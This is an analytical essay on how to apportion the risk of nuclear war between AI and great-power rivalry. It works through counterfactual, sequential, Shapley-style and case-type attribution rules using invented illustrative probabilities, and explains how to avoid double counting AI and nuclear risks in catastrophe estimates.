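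Nobody has made a mistake here. The extra wars happen in 20 more futures out of 100. If a great-power war has a 35% chance of turning nuclear, against 5% in peacetime, each extra war adds 30 points to the risk in its future, and 20% of 30 is 6. If the chance is 55%, each extra war adds 50 points, and 20% of 50 is 10. In the same way, making wars more dangerous matters little if there are few wars. Frequency alone is worth 6 points and danger alone is worth 2. The other 4 exist only because AI does both, and the order decides who gets them. (Averaging over the orders is one way to settle it.)

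The useful starting point for evaluating a policy is the projected world. An agreement that prevented all the extra wars but left wars as dangerous as AI had made them would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Safeguards that made wars no more dangerous than they would be without AI, but did not reduce their number, would cut it from 20% to 14%. These reductions of 10 and 6 points add up to more than AI's whole contribution because the 4 shared points, which either policy would remove on its own, are counted twice.

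Great-power war also has a counterfactual share, which is larger than AI's. Ruling out great-power war in the projected world would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, a share of 75%. The risk would then be 5% with or without AI, so in this example all 12 percentage points that AI adds to the risk come through great-power war.

### Which wars become more dangerous

AI might not change the wars that would have happened anyway, but add new ones that are more likely to turn nuclear. The rise from 35% to 55% could therefore also mislead readers into thinking that AI makes any given war more likely to turn nuclear.

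Without AI, 10 of the 100 futures have a great-power war, and 3.5 of those wars turn nuclear. AI could leave those ten wars and their 35% risk unchanged but add 20 more wars, perhaps attacks on a rival's AI programme. If 13 of these (65%) turn nuclear, the total is 16.5 nuclear wars out of 30, or 55%, though no war that would have happened anyway has become more dangerous. In that case, safeguards aimed at the original ten wars, say over Taiwan, would do nothing about AI's part in the risk, although the table seems to support them.

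Splitting the risk from great-power war into frequency and danger is arithmetically sound, but it doesn't yet describe how AI causes nuclear wars. That would require specifying which wars AI adds.

The result is also very sensitive to the 10% chance of a great-power war without AI. 80,000 Hours counts about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, roughly 2% a year, which comes to about 45% over 30 years. On that record, even the 30% chance with AI looks low. There are reasons to think such wars have become rarer since 1945, including nuclear deterrence and trade, but at the old rate there would still have been a 20% chance of going the next 80 years without one. If the chance of a great-power war without AI were 25% instead of 10%, and everything else stayed the same, the risk of nuclear war without AI would be 12.5%, and AI's share would fall from 60% to 37.5%.

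### The mistake of holding great-power war fixed

Estimates that hold future tension between the great powers fixed leave out part of AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war. Estimates that hold great-power war fixed do too, and the illustration shows how large the error can be.

An analyst who keeps the chance of great-power war at 30% and removes AI gets a nuclear war risk of 14%, and concludes that AI adds 6 points to reach the total of 20%, a share of 30%. If they look only at futures with a great-power war, the risk is 55% with AI and 35% without, which gives a share of 36%. If they look only at futures in which the great powers stay at peace, the risk is 5% with or without AI, and they conclude that AI has no effect. Each result correctly answers a narrower question, but none is AI's total effect, because each comparison leaves out the great-power wars that AI causes.

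A survey can easily leave out AI's effect on the chance of a great-power war. "If the United States and China went to war, how much would AI raise the chance of nuclear use?" is a sensible question for someone designing a military hotline, but it assumes the war has started. To estimate AI's total effect, researchers also have to ask how likely that war is with and without AI.

### When rivalry speeds up AI

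Great-power conflict can also affect the risk from AI. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a war between major powers, or even worse relations, would make it harder for countries and AI companies to coordinate, and would increase the technological competition that makes AI more dangerous. 80,000 Hours likewise expects governments to neglect safety to move faster when relations are tense. The Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people.

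Rendall and colleagues consider the gravest danger of an AI race to be that everyone could lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than people. This danger is new, and it adds to the risks of losing the race or stumbling into a war, which countries also faced in earlier arms races. Clare was less sure about the effect of tension in general, because states that feel threatened also build defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere at once.

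Rivalry causes risky AI and risky AI causes rivalry, but attribution is much easier when the events are dated, because then no event causes itself. Suppose a crisis over Taiwan in 2031 leads both governments to rush AI into their armed forces, and the rushed systems make a war more likely in 2038. In a reference world where AI stays at its 2026 level, the 2031 crisis can still happen, but there is no new AI to rush. The extra danger in 2038 is gone, so it counts toward AI's share. It would also be gone if the 2031 crisis had never happened, so it counts toward rivalry's share as well.

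Because of the loop, some of the 1.7 percentage points that Ord attributes to great-power war must come from AI catastrophes caused by a war or an arms race, and his one-in-ten estimate for AI also includes these catastrophes.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars could put the same pressure on AI. An army that is losing has less patience for safety testing, and a government short of officials might let AI systems make decisions it would otherwise leave to people. They call this the most speculative part of their paper. But commanders at war might equally prefer weapons they can predict, and making a system safe might not reduce its performance much.

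### Small wars that become big ones

Their better-developed argument concerns an earlier link in the chain. They look at civil wars, proxy wars, and wars in which at most one side is a great power, and ask whether these make great-power war more likely as AI improves. They use two multiplicative models. Model A follows a particular small war as it grows:

$$R_{\text{small wars}} \times R_{\text{involvement}} \times R_{\text{escalation}} \times (1 - R_{\text{de-escalation}}).$$

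The terms are how often small wars occur that might plausibly attract great powers, the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure toward a direct clash, and the chance that nobody manages to defuse it. (The researchers label the product a probability of great-power war "given" a small war, but since it starts with a rate of small wars, it is really a rate of great-power wars.)

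If there were two such small wars a year, each with a 20% chance of involvement, a 5% chance of escalation and a 90% chance that diplomats defuse the crisis (all invented numbers), the annual chance of a great-power war would be 0.2%. If diplomats succeeded only 80% of the time, that chance would double. When diplomats defuse nearly all crises, a small drop in their success rate therefore greatly raises the risk of war.

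Kempkey and colleagues don't take much comfort from the Cold War, in which dozens of proxy wars led to no war between the superpowers. They argue that the pressure toward war was high and that people managed it, sometimes barely. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week. Managing the pressure depended on leaders having hours to decide, on working channels between Washington and Moscow, and on patrons controlling their proxies loosely enough to distance themselves from what the proxies did. AI could weaken all three conditions through faster weapons, convincing fakes and closer links between patrons and proxies, though it could also improve early warning.

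The zero is less informative than it looks, for two further reasons. First, if 40 proxy wars each had a 2% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would be a 45% chance that none did. Second, the zero covers only wars between the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, so anyone who counts the China of 1950 as a great power has one case of a great-power war.

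The researchers also give a good counterargument. States use proxies partly to avoid fighting each other. Russia pursued its aims in eastern Ukraine through proxies from 2014, and its relations with NATO became far more dangerous when it abandoned that approach and invaded in 2022.

Model B is about the background. It multiplies the rate of crises between great powers by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and then by an "instability effect", which is 1 if small wars make no difference and more than 1 if they make things worse:

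$$E_{\text{instability}} \times R_{\text{crisis}} \times R_{\text{crisis to war}}.$$

Small wars could make great-power war more likely by breaking up alliances, eroding norms or filling the news with fakes. They can also serve as testing grounds for military AI. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage with machine vision and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Russia trades battlefield lessons with China, Iran and North Korea. The researchers are nearly certain that such wars speed up the development of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, because cheap drones may favour defenders and arms races seem to be dangerous mainly between states that are already rivals, though that includes the United States and China.

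Model B's product is the whole risk of great-power war from crises, including the part that would exist without any small wars. Suppose there is a crisis every two years, 2% of crises become great-power wars, and the instability effect is 1.2. The product is 1.2% a year, but the risk would be 1% without small wars, so they add only 0.2 percentage points. The 1% has to be subtracted, as with any other risk factor.

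Kempkey and colleagues don't assign values to the terms in either model or give a total. Their ratings, such as "somewhat likely" for more escalation, express confidence that a term will increase but not how much, so they can't be multiplied to estimate the risk. They also don't model how the pathways affect each other. Better-armed proxies would give their patrons more reason to intervene, so treating the pathways separately understates the risk. But the spread of AI weapons drives several pathways at once, so separate treatment also counts the same trend more than once. The researchers don't estimate which error is bigger. All the pathways also depend on advanced AI reaching smaller states and armed groups, and the researchers don't forecast when it will.

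In the illustration, the 30% already includes great-power wars that grow out of smaller ones, so a separate allowance for small wars would count them twice. The 5% covers small wars that turn nuclear without drawing in two great powers. How a war is classified depends on which countries count as great powers. Clare includes India, so a border war between India and China is a great-power war under that definition. Someone who reserves the term for the United States, China and Russia would put the same war, and any nuclear exchange that followed, under the 5%.

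## Dividing responsibility among causes that interact

AI and hostility between the great powers may each be most dangerous when combined with the other. If so, part of the risk of nuclear war depends on both, and working out how much of the total risk is due to each requires a rule for dividing that part. Several such rules give very different answers from the same probabilities.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

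So far the illustration has compared a world with AI to one without it. Varying great-power tension as well gives four worlds. "Tension" here means hostility between the great powers that has sources other than AI, such as Taiwan. Any hostility that AI creates counts as an effect of AI, so it is absent from the worlds without AI. The two new figures, 4% and 6%, are invented, like the earlier ones.

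| Invented risk of nuclear war over 30 years | Without tension | With tension |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 4% | 8% |
| **With AI** | 6% | 20% |

Removing AI cuts the risk from 20% to 8%, so AI's counterfactual share is 60%. Removing tension cuts it from 20% to 6%, a share of 70%. Removing both cuts it to 4%, the risk from all other causes, so their joint share is 80%, even though their separate shares add up to 130%.

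With neither cause, the risk is 4%. AI alone adds 2 points and tension alone adds 4, so together they would add 6 if they didn't interact. In the table they add 16. The other 10 points, half of the total risk, arise only when both causes are present, so removing either one eliminates all 10. Adding the two shares therefore counts these points twice, which produces the extra 50%.

The separate shares of two causes can add up to more than their joint share even if each cause multiplies the risk by a fixed factor. If the risk were 4% without AI or tension, AI always multiplied it by 1.5, and tension always doubled it, the risk with both would be 12%. AI's share would be 33% and tension's would be 50%, which add up to 83%, but their joint share would be 67%.

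Epidemiologists often get sums like these. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, credit Rowe and colleagues with the explanation that a person with two risk factors can avoid a disease in more than one way. They also cite a study of childhood astrocytoma, a type of brain tumour, that attributed 55.8% of cases to birthweight and 52.1% to processed lunch meat the mothers ate, but only 79.1% to the two together. The researchers had adjusted each figure for the other risk factor, but this did not remove the overlap.

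Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate over whether a total above 100% is acceptable. It has to be acceptable for counterfactual shares, because each share compares the projected world with a different alternative, and their sum doesn't correspond to any alternative.

In *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, Erren and Morfeld (2011) go further and claim that the shares can fail to add up even if nobody has both exposures. In their example, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk and another 30% have one that triples it. They calculate shares of 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to more than the share for both together. But they get this result by applying Levin's formula to each exposure as if everyone without it had the baseline risk, when some of those people have the other exposure. Removing each exposure in turn cuts the total risk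 by 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the joint share of 44.4%. The shares for AI and tension would also add up if the two never occurred in the same future, but that is hard to imagine.

### Removing causes one at a time

In 1995 Eide and Gefeller proposed a way to make the shares add up. An analyst removes the causes in some order and assigns each one the further reduction it brings. If $S$ is the set of causes already gone, the sequential share of the next cause, $j$, is

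$$\text{share}(j \mid S) = \frac{P(\text{war without } S) - P(\text{war without } S \text{ and } j)}{P(\text{war})}.$$

The illustration has two possible orders:

| Order | AI's share | Tension's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Tension first | 10% | 70% | 80% |

The total is 80% in both rows, and Ferguson and colleagues show that sequential shares always sum to the joint share. But AI's share is 60% in one row and 10% in the other, although nothing about AI differs between them. When tension is counted first, its share includes all 10 of the shared points, which leaves only 2 for AI.

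According to Mason and Tu, Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the cause that has the largest share on its own. In one of their examples, smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together for 51.2%, so dust got the remaining 10.0%. Mason and Tu prefer to take causes in the order they occur, so a mother's smoking goes before her baby's low birthweight.

Both conventions would probably put tension before AI, since tension has the larger share and predates modern AI. AI would then get 10%. That figure is a poor guide to what AI adds in the projected world, where the tension remains. It would be the right figure for a government that had already settled its disputes with rivals and wanted to know how much more it could gain by dealing with AI.

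The causes can also change each other. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of removing high blood pressure from a population that has already improved its diet. This prevents fewer strokes than it would have without the better diet, partly because the diet has already prevented some and partly because it has lowered people's blood pressure. They say the usual calculations include only the first effect. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, warn that ignoring such causal links between risk factors biases the estimates.

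Since rivalry also speeds up AI, the 6% in the table must be the risk with the AI that a calm world would build, which may be much safer than the AI people now expect. A forecaster who assumes today's arms race would continue between friendly governments is estimating the wrong number.

### Averaging over every order

Eide and Gefeller also proposed averaging each cause's sequential shares over all possible orders. AI's shares of 60% in one order and 10% in the other average 35%, and tension's shares of 20% and 70% average 45%. The remaining 20% is the baseline, which neither cause explains. In points, AI gets 7, tension gets 9 and the baseline accounts for 4. With two causes, this is the same as giving each cause what it adds alone plus half of the shared 10 points.

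For any number of causes $K$, the formula is

$$\text{average share}(j) = \frac{1}{K!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \text{share}(j \mid \text{causes removed before } j),$$

where $K!$ is the number of possible orders.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had found this rule in 1953 while working on a different problem, which was how a group of players should divide their winnings when they can win more together than apart. He started from conditions that a fair division should meet. For causes of nuclear war they would read:

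1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount, which here is the 16 points that disappear without AI and tension.
2. Symmetry: if two causes make the same difference in every combination with other causes, they get the same share.
3. Null player: a cause that never makes a difference, whatever else is present, gets nothing.
4. Additivity: if the risk has two parts, such as wars that start by accident and wars that start deliberately, a cause's points for the whole are the sum of its points for the parts.

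Shapley proved that averaging over the orders is the only rule that meets all four conditions, so people also call the average share a Shapley value. The proof makes the rule look less arbitrary, but only to someone who wants a division that meets those conditions. Efficiency, in particular, requires the shares to add up to the total. Counterfactual shares violate it, since AI's 12 points and tension's 14 add up to 26 rather than 16, but that is a flaw only if someone needs to divide the total.

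Outside epidemiology, analysts use Shapley values to explain changes in business figures. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, describe a manufacturer whose sales rose from one year to the next while its product, its competitors' prices and the market all changed. They count the total effect of each change, including effects that pass through the other variables. AI's share of nuclear war risk should likewise include its effect through tension.

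The number of orders grows quickly with the number of causes. Ferguson and colleagues studied ten risk factors for stroke, which can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and they recommend sampling at least 1,000 of those orders at random. They could estimate the risk for each combination of factors from patient data, but a forecaster of nuclear war would have to imagine every combination. With two causes, that means four imagined worlds, and with four causes, such as AI, tension, arsenals and human error, it means sixteen. Half of those sixteen are easy, because without arsenals the risk is zero. People already find it hard to estimate the risk in one world without AI, so average shares for a long list of causes would mostly be guesswork.

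### Sorting wars by what they needed

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, reach the same split as averaging over orders, but their method is easier to picture. Averaging seems a strange way to talk about responsibility, because nobody is going to remove AI and tension in a random order. Luo and colleagues instead consider a person who smoked, worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer, and ask what would have happened to that person with only one exposure or with neither.

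They assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, which leaves five possible types of patient. The same types apply to the 20 futures out of 100 in which the projected world has a nuclear war:

| Type | The war happens | Wars out of 20 | AI's part | Tension's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | only with both AI and tension | 10–12 | 50% | 50% |
| AI-only | whenever there is AI | 0–2 | 100% | 0% |
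| Tension-only | whenever there is tension | 2–4 | 0% | 100% |
| Parallel | if there is either | 0–2 | 50% | 50% |
| Doomed | in any case | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The two right-hand columns follow what Luo and colleagues call the active-only rule. A cause that made no difference bears no responsibility, a cause that acted alone bears all of it, and two active causes bear half each.

We can't tell from the four probabilities exactly how many wars there are of each type. Four wars happen even with neither cause, so they are doomed. The world with AI alone has 6 wars, so 2 of them must be AI-only or parallel. By the same reasoning, 4 of the 8 wars in the world with tension alone are tension-only or parallel. If $x$ wars are parallel, then $2-x$ are AI-only, $4-x$ are tension-only and $10+x$ are synergistic, with $x$ anywhere from 0 to 2. But AI's total under the rule is

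$$(2-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}(10+x) = 7,$$

and the unknown $x$ cancels. AI gets 7 of the 20 wars, or 35%, tension gets 9, and background factors get the 4 doomed ones. The general formula, with $r$ for the risk and subscripts for the causes present, is

$$\text{AI's share} = \frac{r_{\text{both}} + r_{\text{AI}} - r_{\text{tension}} - r_{\text{neither}}}{2\,r_{\text{both}}},$$

and for two causes this is always equal to the average share.

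A different rule could leave AI's share uncertain. Someone who thinks AI developers were negligent might want AI to bear 60% of each synergistic war, with the rest of the rule unchanged. AI's total is then $8 + 0.1x$ wars, so its share is between 40% and 41%, and better estimates of the four probabilities would not show where in that range it falls. Luo and colleagues prove that the four probabilities determine a cause's exact share if and only if its percentages for the synergistic and parallel types add up to the same total as its percentages for the two single-cause types. Under the active-only rule, AI's percentages are 50% + 50% for the first pair and 100% + 0% for the second, so the condition holds. Under the harsher rule, the first pair adds up to 110% and the second to 100%, so the probabilities give only bounds.

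The lung cancer example uses Norwegian figures from 1986. The risk was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking only, 0.67% with asbestos only and 4.51% with both. Among people with both exposures, removing smoking would prevent about 85% of the cancers and removing asbestos would prevent 79%. The active-only rule assigns 51.77% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to the patient's own background risk. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026), a related paper by some of the same researchers, assigns nearly the same shares to a tobacco company (51.89%) and an asbestos company (45.67%).

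Luo and colleagues also tried three other rules on the same data. One assigned more responsibility to employers and put smoking's share between 40% and 41%. Another assigned more to smoking and put its share between 61% and 62%. The third assigned more to the patient's background risk, which left smoking with 33%. The choice of rule moved smoking's share by almost 30 points, while uncertainty about types within a rule moved it by little more than one. The researchers say that people with legal or medical expertise have to choose the rule, and that how to choose it is beyond the scope of their paper.

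Courts and companies already use rules that are far from an equal split. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), a mesothelioma case, asbestos exposure at work had raised the victim's risk by only about 18%, so its counterfactual share was about 15%. The UK Supreme Court still held the employer fully liable because the exposure had materially increased the risk. Online advertisers often credit a sale entirely to the last advertisement a customer clicked. Applied to nuclear war, this last-click rule would assign all responsibility to whoever gave the launch order, and AI would get no share unless an AI system gave the order.

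Some of the paper's assumptions fit AI badly. AI could prevent some nuclear wars. That would add types that the table leaves out, and Luo and colleagues say their results would then no longer apply directly. They also assume that neither cause affects the other, but AI and tension affect each other. They apply the formula to a case with both causes present. In a world with AI but no tension, AI would raise the risk only from 4% to 6%, so it would bear a third of the responsibility for a war.

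### When either cause would have been enough

An AI system could misread satellite data and report incoming missiles on the same night that a faulty radar also reports them. If either report alone would convince the officer on duty, removing only the AI system or only the radar fault would not prevent the launch. If a cause is something whose removal would prevent the war, neither is a cause, even though removing both would prevent it.

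Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is the parallel type in the table. If the invented figures were instead 4% with neither AI nor tension and 20% with either or both, removing AI alone would leave the risk at 20%. AI's counterfactual share would therefore be zero, and so would tension's, but their joint share would still be 80%. A government that considered the two policies one at a time would conclude that both were useless, even though together they would cut the risk from 20% to 4%.

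In this version, the counterfactual shares add up to less than the joint share, whereas in the original illustration they add up to more. The sum minus the joint share equals the number of synergistic wars minus the number of parallel wars, divided by the total number of wars. In the original illustration that is 10 out of 20, so the sum of 130% exceeds the joint share by 50 percentage points. If a future analysis found that the shares of AI and tension added up exactly to the joint share, that wouldn't show that the two causes acted separately, because there could be five wars of each type, which would cancel out.

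The average share handles overdetermination better than removal does. AI gets nothing if it is removed first and 80% if it is removed second, so its average share is 40%, as is tension's. The active-only rule gives the same result. Luo and colleagues' rule that assigns more to the patient's background also distinguishes the types, giving each exposure 40% if it would have been enough by itself and 30% if it needed the other. Someone could reasonably assign more blame to a cause that would have started the war unaided, though others might hold AI more responsible for a war that needed its help.

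### The case against dividing at all

Some people think there is no right way to divide responsibility among causes that interact. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar. He concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to their parts in a single event. He was criticizing attempts to say how much of a person's height came from genes and how much from environment.

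In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 essay, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) contrasts genes and environment with forces in physics. If gravity and electricity both act on a particle, one law gives the force from its mass, another gives the force from its charge, and the two forces add up. It makes sense to ask which contributed more. Genes and environment have no separate laws whose results we could add, so he thinks the question has no answer for a single organism. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports that this much is widely accepted.

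AI and great-power tension look more like bricks and mortar than like gravity and electricity, but sorting the wars by type suggests that Lewontin's objection applies to only part of the risk. AI-only and tension-only wars are like bricks laid by different men, and anyone who knew the types could count them. The doomed wars are attributed to neither cause. The objection applies to the 10 to 12 synergistic wars, because no fact about the world makes a 50–50 division more correct than 60–40. Splitting them equally is a convention, and it accounts for 5 or 6 of the 7 points assigned to AI. The parallel wars also need a convention, but there are at most two. Counting wars across 100 possible futures doesn't avoid the problem, because each synergistic war is still one event with two necessary causes.

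Lewontin also warns against the usual substitute of asking how much of the *variation* in an outcome each cause explains. If AI is present in every future but tension in only half, the risk is 20% in the tense futures and 6% in the calm ones. Tension explains the whole difference, and AI explains none of it because it doesn't vary, even though AI adds 12 percentage points to the risk in the tense futures and 2 in the calm ones.

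Rowe and colleagues, quoted by Mason and Tu, make a more practical objection, that average shares unrealistically assume one risk factor disappears completely while the other stays exactly as it was. This objection also applies to counterfactual shares, unless the calculation lets the other factor respond. The average share seems to have a worse problem, which is that it isn't the effect of any action. Removing AI removes 60% of the original risk if tension remains and 10% of it if tension is already gone, but it doesn't remove 35%, the average of the two, in either case.

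The average shares also don't show whether the causes interact. Suppose the risk were 4% with neither cause, 11% with AI only, 13% with tension only and 20% with both. The average shares would again be 35%, 45% and 20%, but the effects of the two causes would simply add up, and removing AI would lower the risk by 7 points instead of 12. Someone who saw only the average shares couldn't tell this case from the earlier one, though an agreement on AI would reduce the risk by almost twice as much in the earlier case. Mason and Tu go too far when they say that Eide and Gefeller's method assumes there is no interaction. The method includes the interaction in the total but divides it among the causes, so the shares don't show it.

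The shares also depend on how the causes are listed. Suppose that AI and tension together add 12 points to the risk, and that neither adds anything without the other. An equal split gives each cause 6 points. If AI is instead listed as two causes, advanced chips and trained models, and both are necessary, each of the three causes gets 4 points. AI's total rises from 6 points to 8, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

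Adding a cause that the list left out can matter even more. Every point in the illustration, including the 4-point baseline, depends on existing arsenals. If the list includes arsenals as well as AI and tension, the average share divides each point equally among the causes it needs. AI gets half of the 2 points that need AI and arsenals and a third of the 10 points that need all three. That is about 4.3 points, so its average share drops from 35% to about 22%. Tension gets about 27% and arsenals about 52%.

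AI's counterfactual share is 60% with any of these lists, because the calculation only compares the world with AI to the world without it. This is probably the strongest reason to prefer the counterfactual share. Anyone who publishes an average share instead could make the list less arbitrary by counting everything a single policy would remove as one cause. Chips and models would then count as one cause in an analysis of a treaty that stops AI, but as two in an analysis of export controls on chips.

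### Choosing a rule

Erren and Morfeld defend the average share as a way to divide responsibility for the excess cases in a population, and for that purpose they have a point. When a court makes two companies pay for one illness, their payments have to add up to the full amount. Likewise, in a chart that assigns every possible nuclear war to one cause or another, the shares have to add up to the total. But most people who ask about AI and nuclear war want to know what would change if AI were different, and answering that doesn't require shares that add up.

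| Question | Rule | Answer in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| How much less risk would there be without AI, if tension stayed? | Counterfactual share | 60% |
| How much less would there be without AI, once tension was gone? | Sequential share | 10% of the original risk |
| How much less would there be without either? | Joint share | 80% |
| How should a fixed total be divided among the causes? | Average share | AI 35%, tension 45%, baseline 20% |

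The choice of share also affects whether the commenter's guess that AI-linked risks account for most of the danger is correct. In the illustration, the guess is true by the counterfactual share and false by the average share, so two people could agree on all four probabilities and still disagree about it. The counterfactual share is the right test because the guess is about how much of the danger would go away without AI.

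The joint share is the one to use for a treaty that would both slow AI and ease relations between the great powers. Adding the separate shares would give a 130% cut in risk in the illustration, and could understate the cut when wars are overdetermined.

It helps to print the four probabilities next to any reported share, because readers can use them to calculate every share in the table but can't work out the four probabilities from the 35% alone.

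## Adding up AI risk and nuclear risk without double counting

Lists of global risks usually have separate rows for AI and nuclear war, and adding the two can count the nuclear risk due to AI twice. In the illustration, the chance of nuclear war over 30 years is 20%, of which 12 points are due to AI. Suppose there is also a 10% chance, another invented figure, of an AI catastrophe without a nuclear war, such as an AI system seizing power or releasing a pathogen. An analyst who adds 12 and 10 to get a total of 22% for AI, then adds the 20% for nuclear war, will report a combined risk of 42% that includes the 12 points twice.

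The chance of at least one of these disasters is only 30%. Out of 100 futures, 20 have a nuclear war and another 10 have an AI catastrophe without one. The analyst has counted 12 points of nuclear war twice, once as AI risk and once as nuclear risk. The formula for two overlapping events takes the overlap out again:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) = 22\% + 20\% - 12\% = 30\%.$$

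The 22% and the 20% are both correct, and the analyst's only mistake was adding them. Without AI, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 30% to 8%, so AI contributes 22 points. Without nuclear weapons it would fall to 10%, if nothing else took the place of the wars, so the weapons contribute 20.

The 30% also depends on the words "without a nuclear war". If the 10% instead covered other AI catastrophes whether or not a nuclear war also happened, and the two risks were independent, the chance of both would be 2% and the chance of at least one would be 28%. The two rows should also use similar thresholds. A single detonation in war meets the illustration's definition of nuclear war, but few people would call an AI accident of that size a catastrophe.

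### Three ways to keep the books

The cure is to give each possible catastrophe exactly one place. The invented figures fit into a table with causes in the rows and final mechanisms (the event that does the damage) in the columns:

| Percentage points over 30 years | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe without nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Due to AI** | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| **Not due to AI** | 8 | 0 | 8 |
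| **Total** | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Classifying risk by final mechanism gives the column totals, 20 for nuclear war and 10 for AI. This is the easiest rule to apply, since people can usually tell a nuclear explosion from a pandemic. But it makes AI look like a third of the problem, when 22 of the 30 points would disappear without AI.

Someone who classifies nuclear wars by initiating cause uses the row totals, 22 for AI and 8 for everything else. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, does roughly this in its list of AI dangers, which includes wars "caused or worsened by AI", among them wars that start because automated systems miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence. The word "worsened" makes this category broader than the counterfactual measure. It covers a nuclear war that would have happened anyway but kills twice as many people because of AI, even though AI did not raise the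 chance of war.

Filing by cause also requires someone to decide what initiated each war. Many of the wars that would not happen without AI would not happen without great-power tension either, so a list with a row for each would have to divide those wars by some convention. The nuclear row shrinks to 8 points, although all 20 points require nuclear weapons. The rule also fails if AI makes nuclear war less likely. If the two illustrative risks were swapped, so that nuclear war had a chance of 8% with AI and 20% without, AI's row would be minus 12 plus 10, or minus 2 points. The total of 18% would still be correct, but the AI row could not be read as a probability.

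Keeping the whole table and adding each cell once loses the least information but takes the most work. Six causes and six mechanisms make 36 cells, and most of the entries would be guesses. Readers could still double count by adding a row total to a column total (22 and 20), which gives 42%. For a single combined figure, filing by mechanism is probably safest, with AI's 22-point contribution shown beside the total but not added to it.

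The 12 in the top left cell is a net effect, so it doesn't correspond to 12 particular wars. If a nuclear war broke out in 2041, no investigator could determine whether it was one of the 12. The number of wars that would not have happened without AI may also be higher than 12.

This causes trouble when the estimates in the cells come from different people. Suppose one researcher studies how wars start and concludes that AI is necessary for a nuclear war in 15 futures out of 100. Another estimates the risk without AI at 8%. Adding the two gives 23 wars per 100 futures, but the projected world has only 20. The extra 3 are wars that AI prevents, so they count toward the 8% but don't happen in the projected world. A researcher who enters 15 in the top cell has to enter 5 below it, for the wars that happen with or without AI.

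### What Ord's one in ten includes

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum user called MichaelA points out that Ord doesn't say exactly what the 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence" in his table of existential risks covers, and lists five candidates:

1. AI systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want.
2. Systems that are trying, but make catastrophic mistakes.
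3. Systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator.
4. Systems that pursue the values people think they have, which may differ from what they would value on reflection.
5. Systems without goals of their own that do damage as a by-product of their intended function, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Most AI-caused nuclear wars would fall under the fifth. MichaelA sees three ways to read Ord's 1 in 10. It could cover all five, it could cover only some because Ord thinks the rest are negligible, or it could cover only some even though the rest are substantial and appear nowhere in the table. Ord's chapter concentrates on an AI system seizing control, which he finds the most plausible route, and then mentions "other threats", such as deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI. That fits the narrower readings a little better, but MichaelA couldn't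 determine which reading is right, and the text doesn't make it clear.

Double counting would hardly change Ord's total. The overlap between two rows can't be bigger than the smaller row, and his nuclear row is 0.1 percentage points. Even if the AI row already included every existential nuclear war, the combined risk would be 10% instead of 10.1%. In the illustration, the rows are 22 and 20, and counting the overlap twice inflates the total by 12 points. Double counting matters mostly when the rows are of similar size, which is more likely for catastrophes in general than for existential ones.

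Ord's rows in fact add up to more than his total. There are 10 points for AI, 3.3 each for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen human-made risks, 2 for other human-made risks, 0.3 for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together, and next to nothing for natural causes. That makes 19%, whereas his total is one in six, or 16.7%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 17.8%, because a future heading for two catastrophes counts once. Rounding could explain the rest. (Ord says each row could easily be off by a factor of three, so nobody should read much into two points.)

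Popular estimates of AI risk are even less clear about their scope. People in the field often quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction and others something broader. If AI led governments into a nuclear war that humanity survived, the war might count toward one person's p(doom) but not another's. A reader can't tell how much of a p(doom) overlaps with a nuclear estimate without asking the person who gave it.

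### Direct and indirect risk

80,000 Hours deals with the overlap by separating direct risk from indirect risk, in which a nuclear war leaves the world too weak to survive some other threat. A commenter on its nuclear profile says the organisation often sets the indirect risk at ten times the direct risk, and calls such adjustments "very arbitrary".

Separating direct from indirect risks helps when totaling risk across problems, as long as nobody adds the two kinds together. If a nuclear war wrecks the institutions that would have kept AI under control, and AI later takes over, the takeover is an indirect risk of nuclear war and a direct risk of AI. Adding the direct and indirect risks of every problem would count that takeover twice.

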